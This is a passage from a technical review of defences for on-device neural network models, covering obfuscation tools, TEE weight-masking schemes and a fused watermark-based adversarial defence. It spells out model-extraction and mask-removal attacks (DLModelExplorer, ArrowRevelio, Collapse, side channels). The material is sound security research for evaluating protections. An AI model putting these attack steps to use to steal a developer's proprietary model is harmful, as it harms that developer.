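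Some of these changes add a lot of running time. An all-zero layer, for instance, makes the layer it accompanies 70% to 130% slower, so the tool searches for a combination that causes prediction errors within a time limit. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, it found one that slowed the model by only 2%. The predicted list of layers was then 44 insertions, deletions or substitutions away from the true one. In a separate test, also with a 2% slowdown, a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels was predicted to have 207 and 93. However, the predictors had trained only on ordinary networks, and an attacker who knew about NeurObfuscator could train new ones on obfuscated networks.

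Layer branching is the most relevant technique for an assembled model. One version splits a layer into two whose outputs are added, as those of C and W are, so it surrounds the real join with decoys. An outside observer might not be able to tell the real join from the decoys, but someone with the file could, because each decoy joins fragments of a single layer, while C and W each run all the way from the image to a set of scores. That person could also find the copying layers, zeros and duplicate channels in the weights.

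### Disguising the model file

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) tries to stop attackers from reading the model file itself. It works with TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), the most common format for models on phones. An app that uses TFLite contains a model file and a library of code that carries out the model's operations. ModelObfuscator changes both, in five ways, so that only the modified library can run the modified file.

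Renaming gives every operation a random name, so the addition between C and W is no longer labelled as an addition. Across the ten test models, 510 layers shared 50 type names before renaming, and each layer had its own name afterwards. Parameter encapsulation moves the weights and settings out of the file and into the library's compiled code. Parsing the file then reveals that an operation takes an input and returns an output, but not what it computes.

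Neural structure obfuscation replaces the layer sizes listed in the file with false ones. Shortcut injection adds false connections between layers, and extra layer injection adds false layers. In the attractor model, both injections would create decoy joins. The modified library ignores the false entries, so the outputs do not change.

Zhou and colleagues tested the disguise against three tools that convert models to other formats, one parser that reads the file's data directly, and Smart App Attack, which looks for a similar public model to use as a surrogate. Any one of the five changes stopped the converters and the parser on all ten models. Adding a false connection worked as well as removing the weights, which suggests that these tools fail on almost any unfamiliar file.

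Smart App Attack was harder to stop. It found matches for eight of the ten unprotected models. Parameter encapsulation alone reduced this to two, while none of the other four changes made a difference on its own. When all five were combined, the attack found no matches.

The full disguise slowed the models by about 1% and raised memory use by about 20%. It also added 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes to the app, mainly because every renamed layer needs its own code in the library. A later tool from the same line of work, CustomDLCoder, removes the model file and generates C or C++ code that does the same calculation. According to the phone survey by Huang and colleagues, this makes the model harder to locate and extract.

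### Hiding gradients and hiding construction

Zhou and colleagues also claim that ModelObfuscator prevents white-box gradient attacks. They tried FGSM, PGD and a similar method, BIM. TFLite files do not support gradients, so they first converted the unprotected models to PyTorch, which does, and all three attacks worked. The converters could not read the obfuscated models, so the attacks could not be run on them.

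That is a finding about the converters. The obfuscated models return the same outputs as the originals, so they have the same gradients, and an attacker can estimate these just by running the model. For each pixel, the attacker runs it once with the pixel slightly brighter and once with it slightly darker:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{J(x + h e_i) - J(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here h is the size of the change and e_i restricts it to pixel i. An image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 1,568 runs. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, an obfuscated copy of LeNet, a small network, took 1.6 seconds for 1,000 runs. At that speed, a full gradient would take about 2.5 seconds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop query-based attacks, but consider them less effective.

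Other defences that relied on unusable gradients had already failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recent defences against adversarial examples, seven of which relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. The paper's attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially. One technique runs the model unchanged in the forward direction, but replaces the step that makes gradients unusable with a smooth approximation when computing them.

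Hiding how a model is built is a different aim from hiding its gradients, since the attractor defence needs the gradients of M to work. The attacker lacks the gradient of C alone. They could get it with a variant of the 2018 technique, by running M unchanged and treating W's output as a constant when computing gradients. This requires knowing which operations belong to W. An obfuscator for an assembled model has to hide that information, and a converter's failure to open the file is weak evidence that it does.

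### Recording the values while the model runs

A year after ModelObfuscator, members of the same group broke it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMO*, built an instrumentation tool called DLModelExplorer, which works in four steps:

1. It feeds the model made-up inputs and traces which code runs. The library uses each operation's random name to find the matching code, so the attacker can follow the same link.
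2. It inserts recording code at the point where the library loads an operation's weights. Wherever the developer has hidden them, the correct values have to be there by then.
3. It replaces the operations one at a time with a step that copies input to output. If the result stays the same, the operation was a fake.
4. It works out what each remaining operation does. For operations with weights, the sizes of the input, weights and output are enough. For the others, it tries known operations until one reproduces the recorded output.

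On the same ten models, the tool recovered 98.76% of the weights to within 0.0001. It distinguished real operations from fake ones 99.89% of the time and identified the type of 98.39% of operations. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model. Zhou and colleagues left out false layer sizes and false shortcuts, which they considered the weakest of the five changes. TFLite has an official function that reports the real sizes, and an attacker can test a shortcut by deleting it and checking that the model still works.

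Once the operations and weights are restored, C and W are again two branches that meet at an addition, and the attacker can cut the graph there. But the attacker may not need to recover any weights. If the addition is still a separate step, C(x) is in memory as one of its two inputs every time the model runs. An attacker who finds the addition and records that input can query C without W, and then get the gradient of C alone with two runs per pixel.

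Huang and colleagues' survey describes a general weakness that such attacks exploit. No matter how a developer hides the structure and weights, the device must combine them into the original function whenever somebody uses the model legitimately, and this leaves intermediate values that an attacker can recover.

### What DynaMO changed

DynaMO, the replacement for ModelObfuscator, never restores the original weights. It multiplies one operation's weights by a number a, then corrects for this in the weights of a later operation, chosen at random from those where the correction is mathematically valid. The attacker sees two ordinary operations with ordinary-looking weights. If the next operation instead began by dividing by a, the extra division would be visible in the code, and the attacker could read a from it.

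Many phone models use a version of ReLU that also caps values, for example at 6, and scaling interferes with the cap. To correct for this, DynaMO adds an operation that undoes the scaling and applies the cap again. Suppose a unit's value is 10, which the cap would normally reduce to 6. Scaling by a = 0.5 makes the value 5, which passes under the cap. The added operation then doubles it to 10 and caps it at 6. Replacing the added operation with a copying step changes the model's output, so DLModelExplorer mistakes the operation for an original one.

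| Result of DLModelExplorer | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights recovered | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Real and fake operations told apart | 99.89% | 60.04% |
| Operation types identified | 98.39% | 57.60% |

DynaMO needed slightly more time and memory than ModelObfuscator, and its outputs differed from the original model's by less than one part in a million.

These numbers overstate the protection for an assembled model. Zhou and colleagues count a weight as recovered only if it matches the original value, so a weight that DynaMO has multiplied by 0.5 counts as unrecovered. But rescaled weights are good enough for someone separating C from W. Instrumentation records the weights the model uses, so an attacker who copies all of them, along with the added operations, should get a working model with its branches intact.

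The drop in identified types is also partly due to how the percentage is calculated, because DLModelExplorer classified nearly all of the added operations as real, and each of these lowers the percentage. On six of the ten models, the share of types identified was within two points of the share of operations correctly classified as real or fake, which suggests that the tool still recognised almost all the real ones.

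Zhou and colleagues tested DynaMO against DLModelExplorer and existing file-reading tools. They did not redesign their attack to look for matching scale factors or to use the recorded weights unchanged.

### Disguising compiled models

Some developers use a compiler such as TVM to ship a model as a compiled program, with no model file for a parser to read. In *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether ordinary software obfuscators can protect these programs. They applied four obfuscators to six models and attacked the results with an extended version of BTD, a decompiler that runs the program and records its instructions. The extended BTD recovered 98.5% of the operations, including their types and sizes.

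Compiled networks are easy targets for several reasons. The compiler usually puts each major operation in its own function. Nearly all the code runs whatever the input is, so the attacker can use random numbers instead of a real image. The program computes every output value of an operation in the same way, so BTD can infer the whole operation by tracing one of them, for instance a sum of four inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. Many standard obfuscation tricks rewrite whole-number arithmetic and don't protect the decimal arithmetic of a neural network.

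Zhong and colleagues built NeuroShield to remove these advantages. It has three moves:

- Flexible fusion puts several operations into one function, so that the attacker has to untangle them.
- Fake operator insertion adds alternative paths. The tool measures the range of a chosen unit's values on the training data. If the value falls inside the range, the program runs the real operation, and otherwise it runs a fake one. The random inputs that BTD uses tend to trigger the fakes.
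- Computation reordering changes the order of the loops so that no output value is complete until late in the calculation, which forces the attacker to record more instructions.

The table shows the share of functions that BTD recovered. OLLVM is one of the four ordinary obfuscators.

| Protection | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| OLLVM | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering alone | 100% | 100% |
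| Fusion alone | 12.12% | 62.21% |
| Fusion and fake operators | 3.03% | 47.18% |

Adding reordering to the other two techniques left the recovery rates unchanged but roughly tripled the attack time. NeuroShield made the programs 7.8% to 36.1% slower and up to three times as large. It can also change a model's answers, because an unusual but legitimate input may trigger a fake operation. ESM, a protein model that Zhong and colleagues group with the language models, lost more than three percentage points of test accuracy, while the other five lost less than half a point each.

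NeuroShield protected the language models less well because of how their operations connect. The functions that BTD still recovered mostly combined the outputs of several earlier operations, such as by adding them, or lay on shortcut paths. These functions are hard for NeuroShield to fuse with their neighbours. The addition of C(x) and W(x) is this kind of operation, so the low figure for vision models is a poor guide to how well NeuroShield would hide the join in an assembled classifier.

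NeuroShield also leaves the links between functions readable. Zhong and colleagues did not try to hide them because an attacker can infer them from the part of the program that calls each function in turn. An attacker could therefore trace two chains of functions to the point where they meet, without understanding any of the functions, and then run only the chain that belongs to C. Zhong and colleagues did not test this, but the attack they did test already gives an attacker everything needed to do it.

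The fake operators have a separate weakness because valid inputs follow the real path. Zhong and colleagues argue that attackers rarely know what valid inputs look like, since user data is private and preprocessing often happens elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for a model on a remote server that receives preprocessed data, but much weaker for an image classifier on a phone, where the owner can take a photograph and let the app prepare it. Against that attacker, the results for fusion alone are probably a better estimate.

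### Protection in deployed apps

Many on-device models ship without these defences. In their survey *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected about 210,000 Android app packages and found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. They could take 48.81% of all the models, and 33.83% of the distinct ones, straight from the packages because nothing protected them. They suggest that developers leave models unprotected partly because the available tools work only with particular vendors or frameworks.

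Extraction from memory was less successful. Nayan and colleagues tried an existing tool on ten encrypted models and got no complete, usable model. Some apps resisted instrumentation, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country before they would run the model. The tool also had difficulty finding where a model began and ended in memory. DLModelExplorer's success rates come from models the researchers could run freely, so an attack on a real app may take considerably more work. But these obstacles would not stop an attacker who is a legitimate customer with time to study the app.

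### When the attacker's labour becomes cheap

Structural obfuscation protects a model in large part by making the attacker do more work. Zhou and colleagues concede that someone could reverse engineer ModelObfuscator's modified library, but expect this to take "significant manual effort". DynaMO relies on pairs of matching operations being hard to find, and NeuroShield relies on fused functions being hard to separate.

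AI is reducing the effort this kind of work takes. Huang and colleagues describe REDLC, which uses machine learning to reconstruct a model from a program compiled with TVM. It recovers the graph, infers the type and settings of each operation from the machine code, and produces a version that the attacker can train further.

The task also suits AI agents because they can check their work automatically against the obfuscated model. An agent can run its reconstruction and the obfuscated model on the same images and compare the scores. With instrumentation, it can also compare the values after each operation to locate mistakes. It is therefore risky to estimate how long obfuscation will delay an attacker from the time a human expert would need. A developer who relies on that delay should measure it with current AI agents and expect it to shrink as they improve.

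## Can masked weights and protected hardware keep the parts hidden?

The disguises in the last section fail because the device has to compute with the real values somewhere the attacker can read them. A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, is a region of a processor that even the device's owner should not be able to read. If C, W and the addition all run inside a TEE and only the final label comes out, the owner has only black-box access and can't record C(x) before the addition.

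Running a whole network in a TEE is slow and can take more protected memory than is available. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, put the slowdown at up to 50 times. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *NNSplitter*, cite about 10 megabytes of protected memory for applications in TrustZone, while the 11 million weights of ResNet-18 take about 45 megabytes at four bytes each. A small digit classifier might fit entirely inside. Some of Nvidia's server graphics processors have a protected mode, but those in phones and laptops generally don't. Developers of larger models therefore look for ways to run only a small share of the work in the TEE.

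### Splitting the work

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In the split design, the TEE keeps the secrets and the light operations, such as ReLU, and leaves the multiplications to a graphics processor (GPU) that the attacker can observe. A layer with input X and weights W runs as follows:

1. The TEE turns W into a masked matrix W̃ and gives it to the GPU in advance.
2. When an input arrives, the TEE sends X to the GPU.
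3. The GPU returns XW̃.
4. The TEE undoes the effect of the mask to get XW, applies ReLU and moves on to the next layer.

Some designs also mask X, because an attacker who sees a layer's inputs and its true outputs can solve linear equations for W.

Four masks are common. Suppose X = (1, 2) and

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad XW = (8, 11)$$

| Mask | What the GPU holds | What it returns | How the TEE gets (8, 11) |
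|---|---|---|---|
| Column permutation: swap the columns | $\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 5 & 3 \end{bmatrix}$ | (11, 8) | Swaps the two values back |
| Column scaling: multiply the columns by 2 and 3 | $\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 6 & 15 \end{bmatrix}$ | (16, 33) | Divides by 2 and 3 |
| Sparse addition: add 7 to one entry | $\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 8 \\ 3 & 5 \end{bmatrix}$ | (8, 18) | Subtracts 7 × 1 from the second value |
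| Low-rank addition: add the column (1, 2) times the row (3, −1) | $\begin{bmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 9 & 3 \end{bmatrix}$ | (23, 6) | Multiplies X by the column to get 5, then subtracts 5 × (3, −1) |

The savings appear in larger matrices. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, computing XW takes 589,824 multiplications for each row of X, while removing a rank-one mask takes 1,536.

A dense mask, which adds an independent random number to every entry of W, would hide W much better. But to remove the mask, the TEE would have to multiply X by all of it, which takes as much computation as XW itself. The TEE can't do this in advance, because X arrives only when somebody uses the model. A mask that takes little computation to remove needs some regular structure, which attackers can look for.

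These masks hide the weights but not the layout. The GPU does every large multiplication, so if C and W are separate branches, an observer can see two chains of layers. If the developer merged them into one chain, permuting and scaling the columns doesn't remove the zeros that reveal the two parts. A rank-one mask fills in the zeros, but then, in W's rows, C's columns are all multiples of the same vector, which an attacker can also search for.

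### When the attacker already has one part

Developers often fine-tune a public network on private data, so the final weights are the public weights plus a private change. An attacker can download the public weights and use them to help remove the mask, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Once the mask is off, the attacker can subtract the public weights to get the private change.

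In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested an attack on five ways of splitting a model between a GPU and a trusted execution environment (TEE). Four of the splits put the last layers, the first layers, the largest weights, or a random selection of layers in the TEE. The fifth puts the ReLU layers there and masks the rest. The attacker took a public network with the same architecture, copied in every weight exposed on the GPU, and trained the resulting network on labels from the protected model. The number of queries was less than 1% of the number of training images.

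For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the surrogates reached 88% to 94% accuracy, compared with 96% for the unprotected model. An attacker with the same number of queries but none of the exposed weights reached 20%. The 20% figure is low partly because the attacker had so few queries.

Putting more of the model in the TEE helps, but by an unpredictable amount. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, protecting the last layers reduced theft to the black-box level only when the TEE did 39% of the computation on two datasets and all of it on two others.

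Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to developers training the whole model on private data before splitting it, by which time private information had spread through all the weights. Their alternative, TEESlice, splits the model before training. The GPU runs an unmodified public backbone, and the TEE runs small private slices, the only parts trained on private data. Against TEESlice, the corresponding surrogate for ResNet-18 reached 31%.

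To use this approach in the attractor defence, a developer would have to build C this way from the start and keep W and the addition in the TEE as well, because protecting only W would leave C exposed.

### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

*Game of Arrows* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called ArrowMatch, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each column of a weight matrix can be pictured as an arrow. Scaling changes the arrows' lengths and permutation changes their order, but neither changes their directions. Fine-tuning hardly changes the directions either, so the attacker can match each masked column to the public column that points nearly the same way.

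Suppose the developer of the matrix W above had fine-tuned it from a public matrix with the columns (2.1, 2.9) and (0.9, 5.1), then scaled and swapped the columns. The GPU holds (3, 15) and (4, 6). The angle between (3, 15) and (0.9, 5.1) is about 1 degree, compared with 25 degrees for (2.1, 2.9), so the attacker can clearly match (3, 15) to (0.9, 5.1). The attacker then divides their lengths to get an estimated scale of 2.95 (the true value is 3) and recovers the column as (1.02, 5.08) instead of (1, 5). Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, so unrelated columns are even easier to tell apart. ArrowMatch then refines the lengths using labels from the protected model.

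Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which turns the arrows before shuffling them. It replaces each column w_i with

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

where p_i and q_i are secret numbers and v is a secret vector shared by all columns. This combines a scaling with a rank-one addition, so the TEE can still undo it cheaply. ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch to near the black-box level.

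ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. The task in LWE is to find a secret from many random linear equations, each with a small error, in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number. Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction. The designers needed to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE, but they only rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to look like LWE. The rewritten equations also don't match LWE exactly, because rounding the weights to whole numbers introduces a scale factor that doesn't cancel, and the quantities that LWE requires to be independent all depend on the model's weights.

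The scheme's proof is flawed, and Liu and colleagues also broke the scheme itself with an attack called ArrowRevelio. Every column moves along the same line v, so the columns vary most in that direction. A singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much a set of columns varies along them, therefore identifies it. The attacker removes that direction from the masked and public columns, matches what is left, and then fits p_i and the amount of v in each column. Liu and colleagues predict from their analysis that the mask stands out more in wider layers.

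ArrowRevelio needs one masked copy and the public base model, but no queries. Across six combinations of model and task, it matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. On classification tasks, the recovered models gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

A developer could use many shared directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model, in a task with two possible answers. With 64 directions, the recovered model agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48%, about what guessing would give, even though the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns. But removing a 512-direction mask from a 768-by-768 layer takes 786,432 multiplications per row, a third more than the layer itself.

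### Collapse

In September 2026, in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou and colleagues treated the whole family at once. They expressed seven published schemes in terms of the four masks and proved that every combination of them has the form

$$\tilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where S is a sparse addition, L a low-rank addition, D a column scaling and Π a permutation. Two permutations in a row are just another permutation, for example, and scaling a low-rank mask gives another low-rank mask. Stacking more layers of these masks can make S denser or raise the rank of L, but it never produces a new kind of protection.

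The directions of the columns survive all four operations. Permutation and scaling never mix columns. A sparse addition changes too few of a column's entries to turn its direction far. A low-rank addition changes the columns only along a few directions.

The attack, Collapse, assumes that the TEE regularly changes its secrets, as several schemes do to limit what an attacker can learn. The attacker saves at least four differently masked copies of each matrix and works in three steps:

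1. Align the columns. The attacker puts a group of columns from one copy next to an equally large group from another and computes the rank of the result. With masks of rank 2 and groups of 32 columns, the rank is 36 if both groups come from the same original columns, and one higher for each column without a counterpart. By swapping columns and watching the rank, the attacker pairs up all of them.
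2. Remove the low-rank addition. For two aligned copies, the attacker takes two separate groups of columns and finds the directions common to both, which are those of the masks. A second pair of copies has masks in other directions. Together, the pairs determine each column without its low-rank mask.
3. Match and fine-tune. The attacker matches the columns to the public model by direction, as in ArrowMatch, and adjusts their lengths. They replace the entries that differ most from the public model, which are probably the sparse addition, with public values. They then train the model on at most 1% as much data as the developer used.

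Changing the secrets more often therefore gives the attacker more to compare. Zhou and colleagues point out that it can weaken the protection.

They tested Collapse on BERT, ViT and two Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in ten combinations of model and task. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy. The black-box reference is a public model fine-tuned on the same small amount of data. LoRO uses a low-rank addition, and TSQP uses column scaling.

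| Model and task | Black-box reference | LoRO | TSQP | ArrowCloak | All four masks | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 68.4% | 90.4% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| BERT, MNLI | 45.8% | 84.9% | 84.5% | 83.6% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.5% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 96.7% |
| Average of all ten | 62.5% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

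These figures come from single runs on the masked matrices, not on complete products, but the gap to the black-box reference is far too large to be due to chance.

The attack would be harder on a private classifier with no public relative. The attacker would still get the columns of each layer, because the first two steps don't use the public model, but would not know their order or scale. Any sparse addition would also remain.

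### Mixing the columns

Zhou and colleagues then proposed two masks that do change the directions. One replaces each column with a combination of two columns, and the other also mixes the rows and adjusts the input to compensate. Both need little computation because each new column or row combines only a few old ones. Together with the additive masks, they reduced Collapse's average accuracy to 62%, level with the black-box reference. A protected block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

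Zhou and colleagues stress that they tested these masks only against the existing version of Collapse, not against an attack adapted to them, and they claim no general security. That caveat matters because ArrowCloak also stopped the attack its designers had in mind. An adapted attack could start by searching pairs of public columns. If the developer mixes only the columns, each masked column lies close to the plane through two public columns, and a layer with 768 columns has only 294,528 pairs to try. Mixing the rows blocks this simple search, but a better one may exist.

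### The claim that the masked weights reveal nothing

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, took a different approach that allows dense masks. They chose the masks of neighbouring layers so that they cancel:

$$\tilde{X} = P X Q_{i-1}, \quad \tilde{W}_i = Q_{i-1}^{-1} W_i Q_i, \quad \tilde{X}\tilde{W}_i = P\,(X W_i)\,Q_i$$

Here P and the Q matrices are random and secret. The output of one layer already has the right mask for the next, so the GPU can run the whole network without returning to the TEE. The TEE only masks the input and unmasks the result.

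A dense mask can't simply be undone after ReLU, because ReLU preserves only reorderings and positive rescalings. So before each ReLU, Amulet has the GPU multiply by helper matrices that convert the dense mask into one that only reorders and positively rescales the values, then reverses the conversion afterwards.

Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model on a GPU and was eight to nine times faster than running everything in the TEE. It left classification accuracy unchanged but roughly tripled the stored size of ResNet-50.

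Mao and colleagues' main claim is that what the attacker sees has zero mutual information with each layer's weights, meaning that it doesn't make any set of weights more or less likely than before. They intend this to hold for any realistic number of queries, even when the attacker chooses the inputs. The claim assumes that nobody can read the TEE, and it doesn't cover side channels or copying the model through ordinary queries. If the claim held, it would also protect the join in a merged model, because the dense masks would fill the zeros between C and W.

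The claim is open to doubt. Its proof assumes that the masks are drawn uniformly from all invertible matrices. No such distribution exists for real numbers, just as nobody can pick a real number with every value equally likely. The design instead draws each entry between −1 and 1. Invertible masks also preserve the rank of a matrix, so the masked weights reveal at least the rank of the original weights.

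The helper matrices raise a more serious problem. One of those the GPU receives for ReLU is

$$M_2 = (Q^{-1}\pi_2 \otimes R_3)\,\pi_4$$

where π₂ and π₄ are permutations, R₃ is a random matrix, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Each column of M₂ therefore combines one column of Q⁻¹ with one column of R₃. If these are (2, 3) and (0.5, 0.1), the result is (1, 0.2, 1.5, 0.3), and the first and third entries still have the ratio 2 to 3. An observer could recover every column of Q⁻¹ this way, apart from order and length.

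If the published formulas match the software, the attacker could use these columns to strip the dense masks from the inner layers. That would leave only reordering and rescaling, which hide neither the function nor the zeros. Mao and colleagues don't discuss this attack. They found no statistical resemblance between the masked and public weights, but that comparison would not reveal this weakness.

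### Decoys and a few altered weights

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) masks convolutional networks by subtracting a secret combination of random filters from each of a layer's real filters. The GPU also receives the random filters, along with decoys, in shuffled order. The trusted execution environment (TEE) holds the secret combination and adds its effect back. Surrogate models reached 0.56 times the accuracy of the black-box reference against MirageNet, compared with 1.14 times against GroupCover, an earlier scheme that mixes groups of filters.

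A ratio below 1 means that the attacker did worse with the masked weights than without them. It doesn't mean that the model is safer than it would be inside a TEE. To save work, Zheng and colleagues also subtract the same combination from every filter in a layer. This leaves the differences between filters unchanged, so an attacker can remove the mask by subtracting the layer's average filter. The tests did not include this attack. The paper is plainly a draft, with a placeholder left in its abstract next to the figure for reduced overhead.

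NNSplitter changes as few weights as possible. It uses reinforcement learning to find the filters that matter most, then alters a few hundred weights in them. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, changing 275 of 11 million weights reduced accuracy from 93% to 10%. The TEE stores the positions of these weights and a single replacement value. One value is enough because the method picks only weights that were almost equal before the change.

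In tests by NNSplitter's developers, an attacker without a public base model fine-tuned a damaged CIFAR-10 classifier on 10% of the training data and raised its accuracy to 49%. An attacker with a public base can spot the altered weights, and Collapse's surrogates averaged 90.5%. A privately trained C would be harder to repair, but NNSplitter would not hide the join, because it leaves nearly all the weights and the whole layout readable.

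### When the TEE itself leaks

All of these schemes assume that the TEE's contents stay secret, and most of the papers explicitly exclude side channels. That is a strong assumption when the attacker owns the device and can open it, run it at will and repeat a measurement thousands of times.

Some TEEs encrypt memory so that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the values directly but can see when they repeat and use the pattern to infer them. Zhou and colleagues list two attacks of this kind on neural networks in TEEs: HyperTheft (2024), which recovers weights, and CipherSteal (2025), which recovers users' inputs. In their phone survey, Huang and colleagues also assume that an attacker can learn from encrypted memory.

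Physical attacks also became cheaper. In 2025, researchers showed that inexpensive hardware placed between a server's processor and its memory modules could defeat several widely used TEEs. Phones are harder to attack this way because their memory is usually soldered in place or stacked on the processor. Software and hardware updates can fix some of these weaknesses, but devices already sold may never receive them.

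A small leak does more damage in the split design than when the whole model is in the TEE. For a 768-by-768 layer, ArrowCloak's secrets are about 3,000 numbers: a scale, a mask coefficient and a position for each column, plus the shared vector. Anyone who obtains them can unmask all 589,824 weights exactly. For NNSplitter, a few hundred positions and one value are enough to repair the whole network.

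## Does training one network to do both jobs hide the parts?

The methods so far leave C and W as separate blocks of weights and try to stop an attacker from finding or reading them. A developer can instead train one network to do both jobs, leaving no separate blocks to find. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the attractor defence, built such a fused model and claimed that an attacker cannot separate the two parts.

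Fusing defeats an attacker who cuts the graph or looks for unconnected groups of units. But an attacker can still read what the shared layers compute, and could probably fit a new classifier on top of them with a few thousand ordinary images. Nobody seems to have tried this on a fused attractor model. The closest evidence comes from research on removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a network.

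### How the fused model is built

Zhang and colleagues started from ordinary image classifiers, a small convolutional network for MNIST and a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. In the fused version, C and W share every layer except the last. The shared layers turn an image x into a list of numbers h(x), called features, and two separate last layers read the same features:

$$C(x) = V_C\,h(x), \qquad W(x) = V_W\,h(x)$$

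Each last layer has n + 1 outputs instead of n. The extra output stands for "this input belongs to the other job". Training alternates between photographs and watermark patterns:

| Input | Correct answer for C | Correct answer for W |
|---|---|---|
| Training photograph | Its class | Extra output |
| Watermark pattern | Extra output | The message it carries |

When both jobs work well, the developer adds the two last layers together, weight by weight, and deletes the extra output. No nonlinear function follows the last layer, so adding the weights has the same effect as adding the scores:

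$$(V_C + V_W)\,h(x) = C(x) + W(x)$$

The result has the same layout as any other classifier of its kind.

The decoder in this model is simpler than the one in the plainly joined model. It uses spread-spectrum watermarking, in which each message is one fixed pattern m and an image x scores highly if the weighted squared difference

$$D(x, m) = \sum_i \alpha_i (x_i - m_i)^2$$

is small. Each message therefore has a single point that matches it perfectly, while quantization index modulation (QIM), the scheme in the plainly joined model, has a matching point close to every image.

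W also learns to recognise whole watermark patterns and to put photographs in the extra class, but no training step requires the gradients near a photograph to lead to a pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured the direction of the gradients only in the plainly joined model.

### Why the sum does not reveal its terms

Suppose the attacker finds the number 5 in the summed last layer. It could be 3 from C plus 2 from W, or 7 from C minus 2 from W. The same is true of the whole layer, because for any matrix D of the right size

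$$V_C + V_W = (V_C + D) + (V_W - D)$$

The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network connects 64 features to ten classes, so it has 640 weights. The attacker could split each weight in any way, so no calculation on these weights alone can recover V_C.

But the attacker doesn't need the original V_C. Many last layers classify well and ignore the watermarks, and any of them will do. The attacker also has the shared layers, and can run them on any image to read the features. The ambiguity of the sum therefore protects the model much less than it appears to. If the device also holds the detector, the ambiguity disappears, because the attacker can subtract W's scores, as in the plainly joined model.

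### How well the fused model defends

Fusing costs little accuracy. The fused model classified 98.3% of clean MNIST images and 89.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 98.9% and 90.0% for the plainly joined model. It was worse at stopping most attacks. The table shows how often an attack changed the label and escaped the detector:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, joined | CIFAR-10, fused | MNIST, joined | MNIST, fused |
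|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepFool | 1.9% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 34.7% |
| OptMargin | 18.1% | 29.9% | 11.8% | 21.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner (targeted) | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Momentum FGSM (targeted) | 10.4% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| One pattern for all images | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

On MNIST, the fused model was also much less effective at disrupting attacks. PGD changed the label of 6.9% of images in the plainly joined model but of every image in the fused one, so the fused model depended on its detector to catch the attack.

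Zhang and colleagues note that they could reduce DeepFool's success to zero by also rejecting images whose class scores are too close together. This probably works because DeepFool stops just after it crosses the boundary between two classes, where their scores are nearly equal. An attacker who knew about the extra check could push the image a little further past the boundary.

The fused model also did worse against versions of PGD that smooth the gradients. These results are for CIFAR-10, with false alarms held to 0.5%:

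| What the attack averages over | Joined | Fused |
|---|---|---|
| Successive steps (momentum) | 22.5% | 44.3% |
| Neighbouring points | 6.9% | 46.0% |
| Both | 24.3% | 46.2% |

The gap cannot all be attributed to fusing, because the two models also use different decoders. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smoothing results to the decoder, since the spread-spectrum one lacks QIM's mix of fine and coarse steps. They did not test a fused QIM decoder or a plainly joined spread-spectrum one, either of which would have separated the two effects.

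A later experiment suggests that the choice of decoder alone can make a large difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, added slightly modified versions of both decoders to a classifier without fusing anything. They measured how often adversarial examples made on one buyer's copy also fooled another buyer's. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the rate was 47.7% with the spread-spectrum decoder and 2.5% with QIM. This is a different measure from escaping a detector.

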